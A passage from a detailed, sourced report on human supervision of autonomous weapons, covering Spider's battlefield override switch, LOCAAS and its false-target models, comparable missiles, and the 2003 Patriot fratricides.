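The American commander in Korea asked to be able to put the munitions in an autonomous mode, without an operator, in some situations, such as when he expected an attack by an overwhelming force. Engineers could provide this by changing the software, and the feature became known as the *battlefield override switch*. With the switch on, a touch on the tripwire would fire the munition directly, making Spider a victim-activated mine, which the Ottawa Convention bans. In the 2001 design, a munition in this mode would destroy itself after four hours.

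The National Research Council recorded three military arguments for the switch. A very large attacking force might present more targets than one operator could handle. Troops retreating under fire could leave the field on automatic to delay their pursuers, without anyone staying behind to run it. The munitions could also guard anti-tank mines on thinly held ground where no soldier could watch them.

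The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, supported the commander. In an April 2001 report to Congress, which Human Rights Watch quotes, the Pentagon said the chiefs considered an operator-only system "insufficient to meet tactical operational conditions and electronic countermeasures". The chiefs called this their best military judgment, and the quoted passage cites no test.

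The switch would have fixed less than its supporters suggested. It would have dealt with operator overload, because the munitions would no longer have needed a command to fire. But the operator had to send the command that turned the switch on, so it would have helped against jamming or the operator's death only if that command got through first. A commander worried about either would have had to switch the field over early, perhaps before anyone had seen the enemy, raising the chance that the first person to touch a wire would be a refugee or a soldier from a returning patrol.

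The stated conditions for using the switch also became looser. In 2001 the example given was an overwhelming attack. By 2004, according to an Army magazine quoted in The American Prospect's *Along Came Spider* (2006), the operator could choose the autonomous mode "if enemy presence is already known or expected", a condition that would be met in much of any war. The magazine did not say who would make that judgment or on what basis. In December 2004 the Pentagon told Congress that the operator could regain control of the munitions at any time, but that would require a working link, and the chiefs wanted the switch partly because the link might be jammed.

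The best argument for the switch was that it would leave the munitions live only briefly. The UN mines protocol permits at most about 39,000 mine-days of danger per 1,000 scattered mines in the first 120 days. A thousand Spider munitions set to automatic for four hours would add up to about 170 mine-days, if every one then destroyed itself. By that measure, even the banned version was more than 200 times less dangerous than mines the protocol already allowed the United States to use. But the Ottawa Convention takes no account of duration, and the Council concluded that merely including the switch would violate it.

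The Council thought that Spider without the switch would have "significant tactical advantages" over the M14 and M16 and pose less risk to friendly troops and civilians. This contradicts the chiefs less directly than it seems to, because the Council was comparing Spider with the old mines across a range of criteria, whereas the chiefs were asking whether it would be enough in the worst hours of a war. The old mines might well do better in those hours, since they keep working when the defenders are dead, but neither side had a working system to test.

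Since both versions were technically feasible, the Council treated the choice as political, depending on how much the United States wanted to comply with the convention. It recommended writing two sets of software, one with the switch and one without, so that the president could decide later. It also suggested looking for a form of override that the convention would allow.

### How Congress forced the removal

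In 2004 President Bush dropped the goal of joining the convention, which removed the main diplomatic reason for leaving out the switch. His policy still allowed self-destructing anti-personnel mines, including a munition that blew itself up after four hours. The pressure to remove the switch came from campaigners and Congress.

In August 2005, Human Rights Watch (2005) called for Spider's funding to depend on removing the override. That December, Congress barred any decision on production until the Secretary of the Army had reviewed the new mine technologies and reported on their possible indiscriminate effects. According to Human Rights Watch (2006), Congress asked for the review because of the override. The Army had not delivered it by the following summer, when the Pentagon awarded a $31 million contract for a first small batch. Scott Stedjan of the US Campaign to Ban Landmines told The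 American Prospect that after hundreds of millions of dollars of research the administration had produced "another conventional landmine with a switch".

On 1 August 2006, Senators Patrick Leahy and Arlen Specter introduced a bill to ban the purchase of any weapon designed to be set off by its victim, even if an operator could also fire it. Leahy had praised the work on operator control, but his office said that Spider's override was "completely inconsistent" with the programme's purpose. In the debate, the bill's supporters argued that the United States already had "reliable technology" for putting a person in control of every such weapon (Congressional Record, 2006). Spider's later test results suggest that this claim was optimistic.

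Spider's autonomous mode was removed through the budget process. In the fiscal 2007 test report, the control station still let a soldier direct the munitions to act autonomously, "if authorized". In September 2007, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Report 110-155* recommended buying no Spider control stations for the coming year and moving the $19.7 million to research. The committee's budget table gives no reason. The U.S. Army's *Army RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2009) shows that the Army spent $19 million that year, very probably the same money, on changes to Spider in response to "committee language".

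DOT&E then wrote in its fiscal 2008 report that the Army had removed the autonomous mode "due to congressional interest and FY08 budget actions". The Army made the change because Congress, which controlled its budget, objected. The 2004 mine policy cannot explain this, since DOT&E cites that policy in its reports from both before and after the change.

The Army still saw a military case for the autonomous mode, and it gave a contractor two years to find ways to "mitigate the loss" of it. In May 2008 the Pentagon's requirements council changed the number of casualties that Spider had to be able to inflict to match what an operator-only system could achieve.

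Congress had thus imposed the Ottawa Convention's trigger rule on one weapon, even though the United States had refused to join the convention and the Pentagon could still use older mines that violated the rule.

### Test results without the switch

DOT&E followed Spider for more than ten years. Its main findings were these:

| Test | Switch | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood, spring 2007 | Available | Software, hardware and manuals too complex; heavy use of batteries; jamming affected control of the field |
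| Fort Bragg, early 2009 | Removed | Still complex; units less able to control and fight the field |
| Fort Leonard Wood, May 2010 | Removed | 15 of 16 missions succeeded, but the equipment was hard to keep working |
| Third follow-on test, late 2012 | Removed | Reliability and reuse problems fixed |
| Development tests of an upgrade, to 2018 | Removed | 81% chance of completing a 72-hour mission without an essential failure |

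The 2009 result gives the Joint Chiefs some support. DOT&E named the loss of the autonomous mode and Spider's complexity as reasons why units were less able to control and fight the field. But a year later, soldiers placed the munitions on time, maintained them and achieved lethal effects in all but one of 16 missions. By then the Army had changed how units used the system and trained them to set up observation posts and keep in touch with the operator, but it had not restored the autonomous mode. DOT&E judged Spider effective provided that operators and observers communicated well and had clear rules on when to fire.

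This success is limited evidence. Spider met the Army's lethality requirement in 2010, but two years after the requirements council had adjusted the casualty standard to suit an operator-only weapon. The published results describe an engineer company defending its position, but no attack on the scale that the commander in Korea feared. They show that an operator can run a protective minefield, but not whether the operator could cope with hundreds of attackers at once.

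Most of the trouble came from the equipment that an operator needs. A control unit permanently disables itself if someone tampers with it, so that an enemy cannot reuse it. In the 2010 test, 22 of 43 new units disabled themselves without any tampering, because their software and safety features were so complex. The Army wanted to use each unit seven times before repair, but only nine of 30 lasted that long. A platoon running a modest field of 20 units for 60 hours could use 86 disposable batteries costing $2,400, or nearly $1,000 a day. Operators also lost their skills without regular practice, whereas mechanical mines need far less practice and no batteries.

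Part of the jamming problem came from friendly equipment. American troops carried jammers to block the radio signals that set off roadside bombs, and Spider operators also depend on radio. After the 2007 test, the test office told the Army to prove that the jammers and Spider could work side by side. The programme manager confirmed in October 2008 that they could.

By then the Army wanted Spider for Afghanistan. Between February and May 2009 it sent 66 partial systems, with full control equipment but fewer munitions, to three brigades there. The test office recommended learning from these deployments, but its yearly reports don't describe how the munitions performed in combat. That information would have been useful, because identifying the person at the wire is much harder where farmers and fighters wear the same clothes than it is on a test range.

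Spider missed both dates set for it in American mine policy, Clinton's target of 2006 and Bush's deadline of the end of 2010. According to DOT&E, the Army declared a first brigade equipped in June 2011. The Army postponed the decision on full production several times. In February 2013, after the third follow-on test, DOT&E finally found Spider suitable for service as well as effective. In Army modelling, it caused 30% casualties under the conditions set in the revised requirement.

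The planned price per system rose as the Army cut its order. According to Human Rights Watch, the Army spent $135 million on development between 1999 and 2004 and then budgeted $390 million for 1,620 systems, or about $240,000 each. By mid-2006 it planned to buy 907 systems for $301 million, or about $330,000 each. These are budget figures, and the Army may have paid a different amount.

A new control station, Increment 1A, was meant to give operators better maps and a way to report the field's position to headquarters, but it brought back the reliability problem. The Army first required a 96% chance of running a field for 72 hours without an essential failure. In June 2018 it lowered the requirement to 91%, but DOT&E put the demonstrated figure at 81%. The Army made no software changes that year. It dealt with several faults by rewriting procedures and manuals, which put more of the burden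 on the operator, and DOT&E told it to fix the software.

The Army also dropped the requirement for the new station to send minefield reports to the classified command network, because there was no approved way to pass data to it from Spider's unclassified system. Other units would therefore find it harder to know in real time where the Spider fields were, which weakens the argument that an operator reduces fratricide. At the end of 2018 the original Spider was in service, and the upgrade had just gone through an operational test at Fort Campbell, Kentucky.

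### Matrix, Hornet and the Intelligent Munitions System

While Spider was still in development, the Army used its technology to field a simpler system called Matrix, which let an operator with a laptop set off ordinary Claymores by radio. The Army planned to send 25 systems to a brigade in Iraq by May 2005. The American Prospect reported in 2006 that a small number had arrived and that the Pentagon would not say whether soldiers had used them.

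Matrix had no tripwires. Its programme manager told Human Rights Watch that electro-optical and infrared sensors detected intruders and that identification was visual. The Pentagon did not disclose how far away the operator could be, or give firm assurances that civilians could not set off the Claymores themselves. The distance matters because soldiers normally fire a Claymore from close enough to see the target. The fragments are most effective within about 60 metres, but Army tests found they could be dangerous up to 300 metres away. The Landmine Survivors Network, a victims' group, doubted that soldiers could identify targets reliably in Iraq, where fighters seldom wore uniforms. Matrix was lawful under the Ottawa Convention if the Claymores had no victim-activated option, regardless of how well its operator could see.

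Engineers used the phrase "man-in-the-loop" loosely, as in the case of Hornet, an anti-tank mine. In an upgrade planned in 2001, a soldier with a laptop could switch a field of these mines on and off from several kilometres away, so that friendly troops or civilians could cross while it was off. In sentry mode, the mines reported passing vehicles and attacked only on command. When fully on, they attacked without a command. The National Research Council described the whole system as having a man in the loop, but that is accurate only for sentry mode, because when the mines are fully on, the operator controls only when they may attack, and their sensors determine which vehicle they hit.

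The Intelligent Munitions System was the most ambitious of these programmes. It merged Track II's self-healing minefield, the search for a mixed-system replacement and another anti-personnel project. The Pentagon had spent $172 million on those three by 2004 and asked for $1.3 billion more up to 2011. Human Rights Watch quotes budget papers describing a network of sensors and munitions that could detect, classify, identify, track and attack both people and vehicles, either under an operator's control or in an "autonomous mode". Software would identify targets, a task that Spider leaves to soldiers in observation posts.

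Congress had intervened here even earlier than with Spider, telling the Army in a 2002 report on the defence budget to ensure that its next "intelligent minefield" complied with the Ottawa Convention. Three years later the Army's plans still included the autonomous mode. By May 2009 the Army was calling the system Scorpion and presenting its first version as a weapon against vehicles alone, with trained operators controlling the munitions from up to 1.5 kilometres away. It planned to equip a first unit in fiscal 2011.

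| System | Intended targets | Who or what fires it | Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, before removal of the switch | People | Operator; victim if the switch is on | Yes |
| Spider, from fiscal 2008 | People | Operator | No |
| Matrix | People | Operator | Not disclosed |
| Hornet upgrade, 2001 plan | Vehicles | Operator in sentry mode; the mine's sensors when on | Yes |
| Intelligent Munitions System, 2005 plan | People and vehicles | Operator or software | Yes |
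| Scorpion, 2009 plan | Vehicles | Operator | None described |

Scorpion was aimed only at vehicles, so the Army could have kept an autonomous mode and still complied with the convention. The Army's budget papers describe only control by an operator and do not explain why. The trouble over Spider may have made the Army cautious about asking the same committees to pay for another munition that could fire by itself. A remotely controlled field also lets a commander send his own vehicles through it.

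## Adding a data link to munitions that search for their own targets

A munition that searches for its own target is harder to supervise than Spider, whose operator works within a few kilometres of munitions that stay where soldiers put them. A search munition flies over an area looking for a target whose exact position was unknown at launch, and it may be more than 100 kilometres from the aircraft that released it when it finds one. In the 1990s the US Air Force set out to build a cheap search munition that would need no operator, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS). The Air Force later paid for a $13 million phase that gave the weapon a two-way data link and an operator. Its researchers also published the mathematics of how such weapons go wrong, which can be used to estimate how much an operator helps.

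### How LOCAAS chose a target

The Air Force wanted to destroy mobile targets such as missile launchers, anti-aircraft batteries and tanks. A launcher can fire and drive off before an aircraft arrives. Gregory Marzolf, an Air Force major who studied the problem, favoured placing weapons over likely target areas in advance, though he accepted that this required intelligence that could predict where the targets would appear.

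The LOCAAS programme began in the mid-1990s as an anti-tank submunition for bombers, according to Parsch's *Lockheed Martin LOCAAS* (2006), an entry in an online directory of American missiles. The weapon was 79 centimetres long, weighed 45 kilograms, and had a small jet engine that kept it in the air for about half an hour, some 230 metres above the ground. FAS's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)*, a 1999 reference page, lists a search area of 33 square nautical miles (about 113 square kilometres) and a target price below $30,000 per weapon for a production run of 12,000. A B-2 bomber would have carried 192 weapons.

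The seeker was a laser radar that swept pulses over the ground and timed their reflections to measure the distance to each point they hit. Software built a three-dimensional shape from these distances and compared it with the shapes of vehicles on its target list. If one matched, the software selected an aim point and one of three warhead effects: a long rod for heavy armour, a slug that could strike from further away, or fragments for soft vehicles. The weapon then destroyed itself in the attack. In the original design, nobody approved the attack or could stop it.

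The Air Force wanted the software to tell military targets from non-combatants, as well as one type of vehicle from another. Laser radar has some advantages for this because darkness and camouflage paint hardly affect the shape it measures. But army and civilian lorries of the same model have the same shape, and the seeker could not identify the driver.

The early tests went well. Savage, O'Neal and Brown (2006) report in *Powered low cost autonomous attack system* that the Air Force's laboratory flew the seeker on aircraft in four series of tests and used the data, which it had kept separate, to assess the recognition software. The weapon then detected, identified and tracked ground vehicles in three free flights. According to Parsch, in March 2003 a complete LOCAAS searched for a target and destroyed it without help.

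### The effect of false targets on a search

A munition that blows up a false target can no longer find the real one. *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) gives a formula for this effect. It assumes that one real target lies at random in an area *A* and that false targets trigger attacks at an average rate of *a* per unit of area. If the weapon reaches the real target, it recognises it with probability *p*.

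If the false targets are scattered at random, the chance of searching an area x without attacking one is e^(−ax). The real target is equally likely to turn up at any point in the search, so the chance of reaching it is the average of e^(−ax) as x goes from 0 to A. That average is (1 − e^(−aA))/(aA). Multiplying by p gives:

P(weapon strikes the target) = p(1 − e^(−aA)) / (aA)

The weapon strikes nothing if it fails to recognise the real target and attacks no false target in the whole area, which has a probability of (1 − p)e^(−aA). In all other cases it strikes a false target. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) derives both results.

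The quantity aA is the average number of false attacks the weapon would make if it could keep searching after each one. With p = 0.9 and aA = 0.5, the weapon strikes its target 71% of the time, a false target 23% of the time and nothing 6% of the time.

If an operator checks every target the software reports, rejecting 90% of the false ones and wrongly rejecting 5% of the real ones, aA falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and p falls to 0.855. The weapon then strikes its target 83% of the time and a false target 3% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and the operator's error rates are assumptions, but 0.5 is a reasonable starting value for aA. It corresponds to one false attack per 100 square kilometres in a search of 50 square kilometres. In Jacques's example of a search that size, the chance of success starts to fall rapidly above this rate.

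The results depend heavily on how many false targets there are and on how carefully the operator checks:

| Expected false attacks in the area (aA) | Operator | Strikes target | Strikes false target | Strikes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | None | 88% | 3% | 10% |
| 0.05 | Rejects 90% of false, 5% of real | 85% | 0.3% | 14% |
| 0.5 | None | 71% | 23% | 6% |
| 0.5 | Rejects 90% of false, 5% of real | 83% | 3% | 14% |
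| 0.5 | Rejects 10% of false, none of real | 72% | 21% | 6% |
| 2 | None | 39% | 60% | 1% |
| 2 | Rejects 90% of false, 5% of real | 77% | 11% | 12% |

A careful operator nearly doubles the number of hits where false targets are common, so even a commander who cared only about destroying the enemy would want one. Where false targets are rare, a careful operator reduces hits by two or three in every hundred, and the reason to have one is to prevent mistaken strikes. An operator who approves almost everything makes little difference.

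Jacques calls the false-attack rate, a, the "single most critical factor" in the success of these weapons, and points out that it depends on the place as much as on the weapon. The rate is the density of objects that might fool the software multiplied by the chance that each one does. He expects far fewer false attacks in a search for a Scud missile launcher in the desert than in one for a command van near a motorway junction. A good result on a test range in Florida would therefore be weak evidence of how a weapon would perform in a town. Newer software has a similar problem. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment will give confident but wrong answers in another.

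The formula also assumes a single target. If the same 50 square kilometres held an average of five enemy vehicles, and any of them was an acceptable target, a weapon without an operator would have an 89% chance of striking one and a 10% chance of striking a false target, according to Jacques's version of the formula for several targets. LOCAAS would therefore have looked much better against an invading tank army than against a single hidden launcher.

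### Other ways to reduce false attacks

Engineers could instead make the software stricter about what it accepts as a target. Kish and colleagues modelled a sensor with an adjustable threshold, where a stricter setting rejects more look-alikes but also more real targets. In their example, the weapon flies over an average of 25 look-alikes. The setting that produces the most hits strikes the real target 53.5% of the time and a false target 32% of the time. If the designer caps false strikes at 20%, hits fall to 48%. Starting with a strict setting and loosening it during the flight improves on a fixed setting by at most 3.4%. An operator with the error rates assumed above would do better than any of these, with 67% hits and 4% false strikes at the original setting.

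Another possibility is to send more munitions, since they were meant to be cheap. The benefit is limited because munitions running the same software tend to make the same mistake when they approach an object from the same direction, so Jacques recommends giving them different approach paths. Munitions can also share information and attack the same target together, but *Cooperative Behavior Schemes for Improving the Effectiveness of Autonomous Wide Area Search* (Gillen, 2001) found that this cooperation alone could not compensate for a higher rate of false attacks.

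An operator can help because people and software make different mistakes, but only if the operator sees evidence other than the software's conclusion, such as the laser image. If the screen shows only a tank symbol that the software placed on a map, the operator has nothing to check it against.

The operator also needs time. If a B-2 released all 192 of its munitions over separate areas, each with aA = 0.5, they would produce about 96 false reports in half an hour, or one every 19 seconds, in addition to the real ones. The Air Force would have needed several operators or a much smaller salvo. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, an article from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, argues that someone who approves machine-generated targets in seconds "is not exercising judgment". The case for a data link is weaker still if the link can fail. In the main example, if it failed on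 more than about 15% of flights and LOCAAS then held its fire, the weapon would hit its target less often than with no operator.

### Why the Air Force added the link

The trade magazine Flight International provides the most direct evidence of motive. It reported that planners had added a man-in-the-loop capability because of Air Force questions about the "accuracy and reliability of autonomous targeting". The demonstration's next phase would last 30 months, cost $13 million and end with a test in which the weapon sent its laser-radar data to a ground station before attacking a moving target. The programme manager, Jack Cocchiarella, also mentioned rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when they may fire. Some of these rules require a person to identify the target, so a weapon that cannot send its data to a person could not be used under them.

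The budget papers give other reasons for the link. The U.S. Air Force's *Conventional Weapons Technology* (2003) lists the design of a LOCAAS data link among work already under way in fiscal 2002, before the first complete test. The stated purpose was to help munitions attack together and to report bomb damage. *Conventional Weapons Technology* (2005) describes the link as a way to give the weapon a new target after release. Neither paper mentions doubts about the recognition software. Savage and colleagues, who worked on the programme, say the link let an operator monitor and control several munitions and also let the munitions scout and send information back.

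These explanations are compatible, because a radio that carries an order to abort can also carry new coordinates, and an official seeking money for it has reason to list every use. But the dates suggest that human control was a later reason for a device the Air Force already wanted. Parsch gives a tactical reason for human control, saying that an attack in which the operator cannot intervene is undesirable in many situations. None of these accounts mentions a general policy on autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had no directive on them until 2012.

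### The October 2005 test

On 21 October 2005 Lockheed Martin tested its LOCAAS weapon with an operator at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. DefenceTalk's *Successfull Flight Test of the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System* (2005) gives the company's account. A small propeller aircraft released the weapon, which flew more than 40 nautical miles in about 15 minutes, searched a planned area with its laser radar and reported what it found.

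An Air Force operator watched a map on a rugged laptop connected to the weapon through the Globalstar satellite network. A simulated intelligence system supplied the approximate position of a vehicle moving elsewhere on the range. When the operator sent the weapon after the vehicle, it left its planned route and turned towards the new target. The operator could also order it to break off or abort. Three simulated munitions searched alongside the real one and joined in coordinated attacks when the operator cued them.

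Lockheed called this an "operator-in-the-loop" test, but the company describes an operator who could redirect the weapon and call it off, which is closer to on-the-loop supervision. It does not say that LOCAAS needed permission to attack a target it had found itself. If LOCAAS did not need permission, an attack would have gone ahead when the operator was too slow or too busy with another munition to stop it.

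The test was good evidence that the link worked and that a person could retarget a small munition in flight. It did much less to resolve the doubts about accuracy, because the operator chose a vehicle that other (simulated) sensors had already tracked. That is a different task from judging whether an object that LOCAAS had reported was a launcher or a bus. The company gave no figures for how well an operator made that judgement, so no public test supports the 90% rejection rate in the example.

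Before LOCAAS had an operator, it had also shown that it could attack alone, so a later user could in principle have removed the operator by changing software and orders, much as Spider's battlefield override switch would have done. Small Wars Journal (2026) similarly warns that forces can update and spread autonomous targeting software for current weapons faster than American doctrine or formal rules can adapt.

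### Why the programme ended

LOCAAS never entered service. FlightGlobal had reported that series production could begin by 2004, and the U.S. Air Force's *Conventional Weapons Technology* (2001) shows an extra $16 million, mostly for more flight tests. But in September 2006, Parsch wrote that a decision to buy the weapon was still pending. Military Periscope's weapons database entry, *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)*, records that the programme was later cancelled.

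The Air Force does not appear to have published a reason for ending LOCAAS. The evidence does not support unease about autonomy as the cause, because the recorded doubts about autonomous targeting had led the Air Force to add an operator before the program ended.

The seeker is a better candidate. Laser radar works badly in cloud, fog and heavy rain. In 2001 the Air Force had preferred it for the second version of the Small Diameter Bomb, which was meant to hit moving targets, but Trimble reported in Flight International in 2005 that laser radar's limitations in bad weather had forced a switch to a *tri-mode* seeker, which combines radar, an infrared camera and a sensor that follows a laser spot. Lockheed made the same choice for a small cruise missile it was developing with its own money. According to La Franchi, the company shelved a plan to reuse the LOCAAS seeker in the missile and kept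 only the warhead. Both decisions came before the October 2005 test, so the seeker was already losing favour when the operator's role was demonstrated.

The Air Force was also about to pay for a new bomb that would do much of the same job as LOCAAS. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Small Diameter Bomb, Part II* reports contracts worth $145.7 million to a Boeing team and $143.9 million to a Raytheon team for competing designs. The bomb was meant to attack moving targets from a distance in all weather. LOCAAS could search for longer, but it had no sponsor with comparable money.

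This explanation is still an inference. The 2005 budget paper lists LOCAAS work through fiscal 2005 and none for the next two years. But it also lists plans for further work on cheap laser-radar seekers, a smaller data link and a "persistent" munition that could wait over an area, so the laboratory had evidently not given up on the individual ideas. LOCAAS was a technology demonstration, and such programmes stop after the demonstration unless a service decides to buy the result. The Air Force may simply have decided not to buy LOCAAS.

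### Brimstone, Harop and the anti-ship Tomahawk

Britain, Israel and the US Navy each had a weapon that searched for its own target, and each later changed course, for different reasons:

| Weapon | Change | Person's part afterwards | Likely main motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOCAAS | Satellite link | Redirects or aborts | Accuracy, rules of engagement and retargeting |
| Brimstone | Laser seeker | Crew marks the target | Rules of engagement |
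| Harpy, then Harop | Camera and data link | Operator picks the target on video | A wider choice of targets, and so more buyers |
| Anti-ship Tomahawk | Navy withdrew it | None | Ships too hard to identify at long range |

Brimstone is a British missile designed late in the Cold War to stop columns of tanks. The first version had a short-wavelength radar seeker and needed no guidance from the crew after launch. A pilot could fire a salvo at an area, and each missile would compare the radar reflections below with the pattern of an armoured vehicle. Crews could set the missile to ignore everything outside a chosen area, which protected friendly troops behind the front line. A missile that found no target destroyed itself.

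This suited a war against massed armour, but not Afghanistan, where the rules of engagement required a person to pick out the target. In 2008 Britain ordered an urgent modification that added a laser seeker to existing missiles. The crew keep a laser spot on one vehicle and the missile follows the reflection, while its radar helps it track a moving target. The motive is clearer than in the case of LOCAAS, because Britain adapted the missile to the rules of a particular war and left the original radar mode available. It had not decided that missiles should never search for their own targets. The laser also makes a radio link to the missile unnecessary, but somebody must keep the target in view until impact, which is often impossible at the distances LOCAAS was meant to cover.

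Israel's Harpy, which attacks air-defence radars, is a *loitering munition*, meaning that it can circle over an area and wait for a target. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) thought it was the only such weapon then in operation that selected its own targets without a person in or on the loop. The people who launch it know what kind of target it will attack but not which specific one.

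Harpy has an easier recognition task than LOCAAS because it looks for a radar signal, which vehicles such as buses do not emit. It should rarely attack the wrong target as long as its seeker can distinguish enemy radars from friendly and civilian ones. But Harpy cannot detect what is beside the radar. If the radar is next to a hospital, no one weighs the expected harm unless the planners already knew the hospital was there.

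Harpy also has a military weakness, because the enemy can switch the radar off. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, later developed Harop from it, adding a camera and a link to an operator, who can choose a target on video and call off an attack. Harop can therefore hit a silent radar, a command post or a vehicle. This wider range of targets seems to be the main reason for the change, since it makes the weapon useful to far more customers. Buyers may also have wanted an operator for legal or political reasons, but that motive is hard to separate from the wish for more targets, because the same camera serves both. Israel did not treat Harop as a correction of Harpy, and its industry continued to offer the older design.

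The Tomahawk anti-ship missile is the clearest case of a weapon that failed because crews could not aim it well enough. It entered service on American surface ships in 1982 and submarines in 1983, with a range of several hundred miles. *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, another entry in Parsch's directory, describes how it searched. The crew launched it in the general direction of an enemy ship. Some distance before the ship's expected position, the missile began to fly a winding path, searched for the ship's radar emissions and used its own radar to lock on.

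The problem was the size of the search area. At 500 miles an hour, the missile would take 36 minutes to fly 300 miles. In that time, a ship moving at 30 knots can travel 18 nautical miles in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 3,500 square kilometres, roughly 30 times the area that one LOCAAS was supposed to search. This estimate assumes that the crew knew the ship's exact position at launch, which they usually would not. Every merchant ship or friendly warship in the circle could be a false target.

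The U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association, says the missile had a short career because the fleet could not at the time identify and target ships several hundred miles away, and because a fast ship could move a long way before a subsonic missile arrived. The Navy withdrew it in the 1990s. On this account, its reasons were practical and did not include concern about human control. But the practical and humanitarian problems had the same cause, because a crew that could not tell which ship the missile would find could waste it or sink a neutral ship.

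The Navy has since returned to the idea. DOT&E's *Tomahawk Weapon System (TWS)*, the Pentagon test office's report for fiscal 2023, describes tests of changes that would let the missile strike ships again. The office's report for the following year records no operational tests of the anti-ship version. The Taipei Times (2025) reported in June that the Navy would begin putting it on destroyers by late September, and quoted Admiral Daryl Caudle calling it a "game-changer" against the larger Chinese fleet. The current Tomahawk has a two-way satellite link that lets a crew change its target in flight. If another sensor is still tracking the right ship, the crew can send the missile the ship's new position, which reduces the area it has to search.

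## Human supervision of air defence systems and sentry guns

A ship's crew under missile attack has far less time to study a possible target than the operator of a search munition, who may have several minutes. A radar 20 metres above the sea first detects a missile flying at a height of five metres when it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second the missile arrives in about 90 seconds, and at three times that speed in about 30. Defence ministries have therefore long accepted air defences that fire by themselves while a crew watches, and US policy exempts most of them from senior review. In 2003 American Patriot batteries twice shot down friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The inquiries that followed provide some of the best public evidence on how well such supervision works.

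### What the crew can stop

Patriot has an automatic mode, in which it fires unless the crew stop it, and a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator has to authorise each launch. In either mode, the operator can abort the interceptor in flight. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the automatic mode is "mostly an all-or-none operating mode". Once it is on, operators have few chances to influence what the computer does.

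Aegis, which links the radars, computers and missiles on many American warships, allows finer settings. Crews write rules in advance, for example to engage anything approaching above a certain speed and below a certain height. Public accounts differ on the number and names of the modes. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), a person takes the last step before firing in every mode except the most automatic, Auto-Special, in which the ship fires at anything that fits a rule. A key-operated switch can block all firing.

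Phalanx, a ship's last defence, is a rapid-firing gun with its own radar. In automatic mode it searches for objects, uses an object's speed and course to determine whether it is a threat, fires, and checks the result. In manual mode a sailor must press a button to fire, but the system does everything else. American officials told CNN that in January 2024 the destroyer Gravely used its Phalanx against a Houthi missile about a mile away. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second would cover that distance in about five seconds.

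| System and mode | Who or what fires | What the crew can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Operator | Any launch, by withholding approval; an interceptor in flight |
| Patriot, automatic | Computer | A launch, by veto or by keeping launchers on standby; an interceptor in flight |
| Aegis, less automatic modes | Crew | Any launch, by not taking the last step |
| Aegis, Auto-Special | Computer, under the crew's rules | Launches, by changing the rules or turning the key |
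| Phalanx, manual | Operator | Any burst, by not pressing the button |
| Phalanx, automatic | Gun's computer | A burst, by ordering it to hold fire, if there is time |

Phalanx does not check whether an object is friendly, so crews have to keep friendly aircraft out of its line of fire. In 1991 the Phalanx on the American frigate Jarrett, set to automatic, fired at a cloud of radar decoys launched by the battleship Missouri, and a few rounds hit the battleship. In a 1996 exercise a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American bomber that was towing the practice target. The bomber's crew survived, and investigators blamed an officer who gave the order to fire too early.

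### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are no airliners or friendly jets to hit. Hawley's early studies found the mode unsuitable against aircraft in a crowded sky, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, the guidance for crews was not to use it. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for crews to approve each step, so in the 1991 Gulf War they switched to automatic to engage Iraqi Scuds. Anecdotal reports described near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley says the Army nonetheless left the war overconfident, then reduced crews' training and experience.

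On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down the second of two British Tornados returning from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait, killing the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, reports that the crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the aircraft began to descend. Its flight path met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew saw the symbol for one coming directly at them. They interrogated the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which should have answered with a code, but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A press report in the AI Incident Database puts the Tornado about 16 miles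 away at that point.

Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the automatic mode. But according to the British account of one of them, the crew launched the missile themselves. They had little to base the decision to fire on except the software's label.

Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone had checked again and returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, was flying his F/A-18 back from a mission near Karbala. UPI (2003) reported that his last e-mail home had listed American Patriots among his main concerns.

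There are two accounts of how White died. In Hawley's, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to have them prepared. He didn't know, or had forgotten, that the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the place where the missile should have been, and the seeker found White's aircraft.

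The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the account of US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which recorded it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that it was itself the target. Each report made the other units more confident, and the centre ordered two missiles fired.

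The accounts differ on whether the radars were tracking White and whether anyone meant to fire. Hawley's seems more convincing on the first point, because Central Command's summary does not explain how an aircraft could look like a much faster missile. The summary adds that operators treated agreement between screens as confirmation. If the same interference affected several radars, three matching reports were little better evidence than one.

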